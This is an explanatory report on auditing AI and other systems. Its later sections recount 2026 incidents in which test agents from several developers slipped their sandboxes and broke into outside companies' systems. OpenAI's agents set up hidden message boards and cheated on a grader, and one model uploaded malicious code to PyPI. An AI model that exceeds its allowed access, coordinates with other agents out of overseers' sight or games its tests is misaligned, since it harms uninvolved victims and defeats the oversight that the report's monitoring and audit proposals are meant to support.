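HireVue replied that it had been open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked to concentrate on a single use of the software. It added that the press release had stated the audit's scope and that it had not restricted the auditors' access. If so, the auditor had considerable influence over the scope, and there was a sensible reason to keep it narrow, because a hiring test for one kind of job is easier to discuss in detail than a company's entire business. HireVue still controlled how it publicised the result.

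Accounts also differ on how open the report was. HireVue told The Markup that it had made the report publicly available. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of auditors, mentions criticism that HireVue put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. Both could be true if anyone could read the report after agreeing not to share it.

Cathy O'Neil, ORCAA's founder, said she could not comment on the HireVue audit. But she told The Markup that she most often loses work because a company's lawyers worry that an audit will find a problem the company can't fix, leaving it without "plausible deniability". The inspection model predicts this deliberate ignorance. An auditor who insists on a wide scope and full publication may therefore get no work. Even so, Rumman Chowdhury, who founded another auditing company, said she had turned down clients who demanded to review her findings before publication.

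The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" to mean inadequate audits that give false assurance and let a company take credit for work it has not done. One example is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to an American regulator. It suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the same period. Such assessments compare a company's conduct with its own goals, so a good result depends partly on which goals it set.

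The charge of audit-washing can also be unfair. HireVue removed video from its interviews, and a narrow audit can be accurate about the part it covers. The term is most useful when a company claims more than its auditor found.

An independent auditor does not guarantee change. In 2020, outside auditors commissioned by Facebook published a severe 89-page report on its civil rights record. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all, and nothing obliged it to adopt any. The Gujarat audits mattered more because they went to a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity.

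### Illinois and California

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, the biggest companies building the most advanced AI models. The law, SB 315, requires each of them to commission an audit every year from 1 January 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the developer hires the auditor, who must have no financial interest in the company apart from the fee. The fee must not depend on the audit's result.

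| Change tested in Gujarat | Illinois law |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No, the developer chooses |
| Fixed payment from a central fund | No, the developer pays, but not according to the result |
| Random re-checks of the auditor's work | Apparently none |
| Extra pay for accuracy | Apparently none |

The ban on paying auditors according to their findings removes the most direct incentive to write a favourable report. But an auditor who reports serious problems can still lose next year's contract. Because there are so few large developers, one contract could be a substantial part of an auditor's income.

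The law has some strengths. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), auditors must have technical expertise in AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Wilson Sonsini adds that developers must give auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. Outside auditors of AI have often struggled to get such access, but Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed in other fields gave auditors some way to see confidential information. Expertise alone would not be enough, though, since Gujarat's auditors were also qualified and certified.

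The public will see less than the auditor does. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that a developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report. This leaves the company some control over what the public learns, but a legal duty to publish is better than HireVue's voluntary press release.

Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Crowell & Moring says it will examine the risks of AI models and what developers do about them. DLA Piper (2026) says it covers compliance with the law's provisions on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. If the audit mainly checks whether a company followed its own framework, a company that promised too little could still pass, the same weakness as in Google's privacy assessment.

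California had no comparable duty when Illinois passed its law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors. As introduced, neither bill included random assignment or payment from a central fund. A register would help companies find qualified auditors and help the state exclude bad ones, but Gujarat could already exclude bad auditors when its auditors were reporting false readings.

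Two reasonable objections to copying Gujarat's rules exactly are that few people have the skills to audit a frontier developer and that a new auditor would need time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that in complex fields, an assigned auditor could stay with a client for more than a year. For example, a state could assign auditors for three years and pay them from a levy on developers.

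Re-checks would be easier to add because developers could keep choosing their own auditors. The state could hire a second team to repeat a random fifth of each auditor's work, beginning with questions that have a documented answer, such as whether the developer ran a safety test before releasing a model. Two honest auditors should nearly always agree on the answers to such questions. The second team would need the same access to confidential material, and developers would probably object that every additional person with access increases the risk of a leak.

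## AI laboratories in 2026: reviews that followed a security breach

Large AI developers' tests record most of what their models do, so auditors have plenty of material to examine. In the summer of 2026, four developers acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. One of them, Anthropic, had the evidence in its own files for about three months before examining it.

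These models are agents, which carry out a task in many steps, writing and running code along the way. Unlike the automated decision systems discussed so far, they do not score or sort people. When one goes wrong, it takes an action, such as entering a company's database, that harms people who had no part in the test.

The developers were running these tests to find out how dangerous their models were. In a typical test, the model has to break into a computer set up for the purpose and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The model works in a sandbox, a computer that is supposed to be cut off from everything else. Developers often switch off some of the model's usual safeguards to measure what it can do without them. With those safeguards off, little else prevents the model from reaching outside systems if the sandbox fails.

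### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found the first of these break-ins itself. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had entered part of its network. The company did not know whose system it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Dubach, a blogger who summarised the company's timeline, writes that the agents entered on 11 July and that Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

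The agents belonged to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert flagged unusual activity on the company's own network on 19 July. On 20 July, its investigators connected this activity to the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. The investigation began with OpenAI's own alert rather than a search of old records or another developer's admission, but Hugging Face's announcement had been public for four days when OpenAI made the connection.

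OpenAI had seen earlier signs. On 12 May an agent that should have been working alone left a note for other agents in a shared software store, which later became a message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet, though it should have had no access. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May.

On 4 July the agents used the shared store so heavily that it crashed. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one weakness and later rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board. The people leading the response did not know how the agents had been using the store. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

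OpenAI took nine days to discover its part in the Hugging Face break-in, a serious attack. By then, 55 days had passed since the first unauthorised internet access, which is how long OpenAI took to understand the problem that led to the attack.

### Anthropic's look-back review

Anthropic found its cases through a look-back review, a search of past records for earlier failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. It began on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, and covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found suspicious records on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April.

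All three incidents happened in tests involving Irregular, an outside company that builds tests and helps run them. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July, six days after identifying the incidents. It had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

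### Meta and Google

On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. The Information reported this first, according to Fortune (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026). NPR's Huo Jingnan described Meta's statement as very brief and vague, and Meta told the BBC that it would publish more once it had established the facts (Ticong, 2026, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*).

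In May, Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test run by Irregular. The incident became public on 18 September, when Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular had told all the affected laboratories about the problem in late July. If so, Google knew for at least seven weeks before it said anything publicly.

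| Company | When it happened | When the company knew | How it found out | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (the victim) | 11 July | By 13 July | Its own detection | 16 July |
| OpenAI | 26 May (first unauthorised internet access); 11 July (Hugging Face) | 20 July | Its own security alert | 21 July |
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | Look-back review after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
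| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly from Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | May | By late July | Possibly from Irregular | 18 September |

Among the cases in the table, only Anthropic's own account establishes that one company's disclosure led another to search its records. Irregular may have warned Meta and Google because of what Anthropic found, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular was also conducting its own investigation. Meta or Google could also have known before Irregular contacted them.

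Google argued that it did not need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, and Gemini had stopped each time before doing further damage. Anthropic's oldest model, by contrast, carried on after recognising that its target was real. But before it stopped, Gemini had guessed a password and entered a real company's system, and the sandbox had failed to keep it off the internet. Google did notify the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

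### Why the records went unread

The amount of material is part of the explanation. At five minutes each, one person would need about 11,750 hours to read 141,006 transcripts. Only six of those runs, about one in 23,500, involved a break-in. Someone who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six, and would have needed to read about 15,400 for a 50 per cent chance.

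Random samples work well for finding common faults, such as the 13 per cent of refusals that Medicare Advantage insurers got wrong. They are a poor way to find a very rare event, however serious. To find one, an inspector needs to search all the records for something specific.

Anthropic finished its review in two days, so the volume of material alone cannot explain why nobody had done one before. Anthropic had learned from OpenAI's disclosure to search for signs that a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. Before that, Anthropic and Irregular both believed the models had no internet access. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

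OpenAI already had automated monitors that could have reviewed these tests. They check the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Before the incident, OpenAI ran them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

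That claim is plausible but probably a little generous. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitoring to catch the kinds of behaviour it had learned about. A monitor is likely to do better on an incident its designers have studied than on an unfamiliar one, much as a medical model does better on the hospital's past patients than on new ones.

There was also no outside complaint, the usual prompt for an inspection. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. An organisation that does notice one may not know whom to complain to, as Hugging Face found. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, its model put malicious software on PyPI, a public registry of programs. The software ran on 15 real systems and stayed on PyPI for about an hour, until PyPI's own security system removed it. Anthropic learned of the incident only through its review.

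Finally, the tests gave results that looked normal, because the people running them were mainly interested in whether a model had found the answer.

### Right answers by the wrong route

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym. The published version of the test requires a model to retrieve the correct flag by exploiting the intended weakness, so a model gets no credit for looking up the answer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag.

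Most of the agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had obtained the correct flag by cheating. They had read the published rules and expected to fail the second check, so they looked for a way to pass it. The version of the test they were taking had no second check, so the extra break-ins could not have raised their scores.

OpenAI could have treated some of the correct answers as a warning. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A sudden correct answer to a task that no earlier model had solved may be a breakthrough, but it is also a good reason to read the transcript. A grader that checks only the flag records the answer as a success without marking it as unusual.

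Cheating also makes it hard to say how capable a model is. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 properly and cheats on another 20. Its score is 60 per cent if cheating counts as success and 40 per cent if it counts as failure. If the tester excludes those 20 runs, the score is 40 out of 80, or 50 per cent.

The way evaluators count cheating can greatly change their estimate of what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR did not consider the estimates robust.

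A test can also understate what a model can do. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of programming problems, each with automated tests that check whether a solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported that at least 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent) had tests that rejected correct solutions.

This rate does not apply to the rest of the set, because OpenAI audited the problems that models often failed. Problems that models usually solved could have the opposite fault of accepting wrong solutions, which an audit of failures would not find. People have little reason to check a test when the scores are good, as with the housing office's software.

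### Whether self-inspection worked

Anthropic's review is the best evidence for self-inspection. No victim had complained, and the company could probably have kept quiet for a long time, but it stopped its tests, searched its records, told the affected organisations and published an account that was unflattering in places. OpenAI also published a detailed report, which covered its failure to follow up the signs from May. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research carried out an independent investigation of the models' behaviour.

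An organisation that strictly followed the inspection model might not have done what Anthropic did, but the model offers a possible explanation for the timing of Anthropic's review. OpenAI's disclosure made a similar fault at Anthropic seem more likely, and journalists were now looking for other cases. The disclosure may also have made it easier for Anthropic to admit a fault, since the second company to do so usually attracts less criticism than the first. However, Anthropic's staff may simply have wanted to know whether they had a similar fault, and the timing would look the same.

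The companies can also fairly say that they ran these tests in unusual conditions. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but less so for Hugging Face, which did not take part in the test.

One argument against self-inspection is that no developer is known to have found a breach through a routine review of its test records. OpenAI's staff saw part of the problem in May, but the company restarted the tests in July without understanding it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. Anthropic found its cases quickly, but only after it learned from another company's accident where to look, and a developer would have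 no such guidance for a new kind of failure.

Disclosure was also uneven. Meta and Google confirmed their cases after journalists reported them, Google about four months after the event. Without the Wall Street Journal's story, a September count of disclosed breaches would have left out three victims.

The public therefore knows about companies that searched their records and disclosed what they found, and those that a journalist caught. A developer that has announced nothing may have searched its records and found them clean, or may never have searched. New York employers that publish no audit present the same difficulty. According to ETV Bharat, even Anthropic's July figure of three incidents later rose to four, when the company disclosed another after a researcher had resigned over safety.

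The companies also interpreted their own failures. Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). The models had received false information about where they were, which is a good argument for this view. But Anthropic also thought one model had gone further than it should have, and the conclusion is favorable to a company that sells the models. An outside reviewer with the transcripts is better placed to make this judgment, and Anthropic was arranging for METR to do so.

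METR had already carried out something close to an untriggered inspection. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. The assessment ended before the earliest known breach, in April, so it could not have found any of the known breaches. An inspection of this kind has to continue, or at least be repeated, to catch problems that begin later.

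### Monitoring and embedded evaluators

OpenAI promised the most direct remedy for unread records. By late August it required automated monitoring of the written reasoning in all training and testing where a model uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system pages a staff member for the most severe alerts, and that person should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also said it was expanding its use of graders that check how a model completed a task. Anthropic promised to monitor its test transcripts more widely and check its contractors more closely.

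Under these measures, each company still inspects itself. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot block METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these publicly without revealing what they cover.

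Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported that same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One Reuters source said Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations.

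Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR is not independent enough, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared building where some of those employees also work. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced its terms, and the right to publish without approval answers part of the criticism. The objection that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority is harder to answer, because a bank has no such power over its supervisors.

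Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, similarly argued that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. John Strand, another security specialist, welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

Krell is right that six researchers cannot read everything. Anthropic's review suggests that they may not need to if they can search the records with software and choose what to search for. An evaluator who could read only what the company handed over would have had little chance of finding six runs among 141,006. The researchers' work will also depend on whether Anthropic's staff talk to them freely. The company says it is encouraging staff to do so, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers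 employee-level access*.

The developers still choose their own evaluators. The Gujarat experiment gives reason to worry about that arrangement, although METR's right to publish makes it more independent than Gujarat's auditors were under the old system. A second evaluator that Anthropic did not choose could repeat some of METR's searches and compare the results.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering whether to turn it into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

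On 3 December, officials met the companies and agreed on some deadlines, which CNA lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those deadlines and the companies' own promises show roughly how much had happened by then.

| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wider monitoring at OpenAI | Required for its more capable models since August, by the company's own account |
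| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Six METR staff in place since October |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Promised by October |
| Internal safety team and external auditor at each company in the accord | Due by 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards for internal controls | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Review of compliance by independent board members | Companies "will aim to" hold it by 31 January 2027 |

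One control in the accord directly addresses the summer's breaches. Each company was to announce, by the end of December, a process for ensuring that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. That would oblige the companies to watch for a failure they now know about. The accord's auditors could look for other failures, but each company hires its own auditors, and none of the deadlines CNA lists is for publishing their findings.
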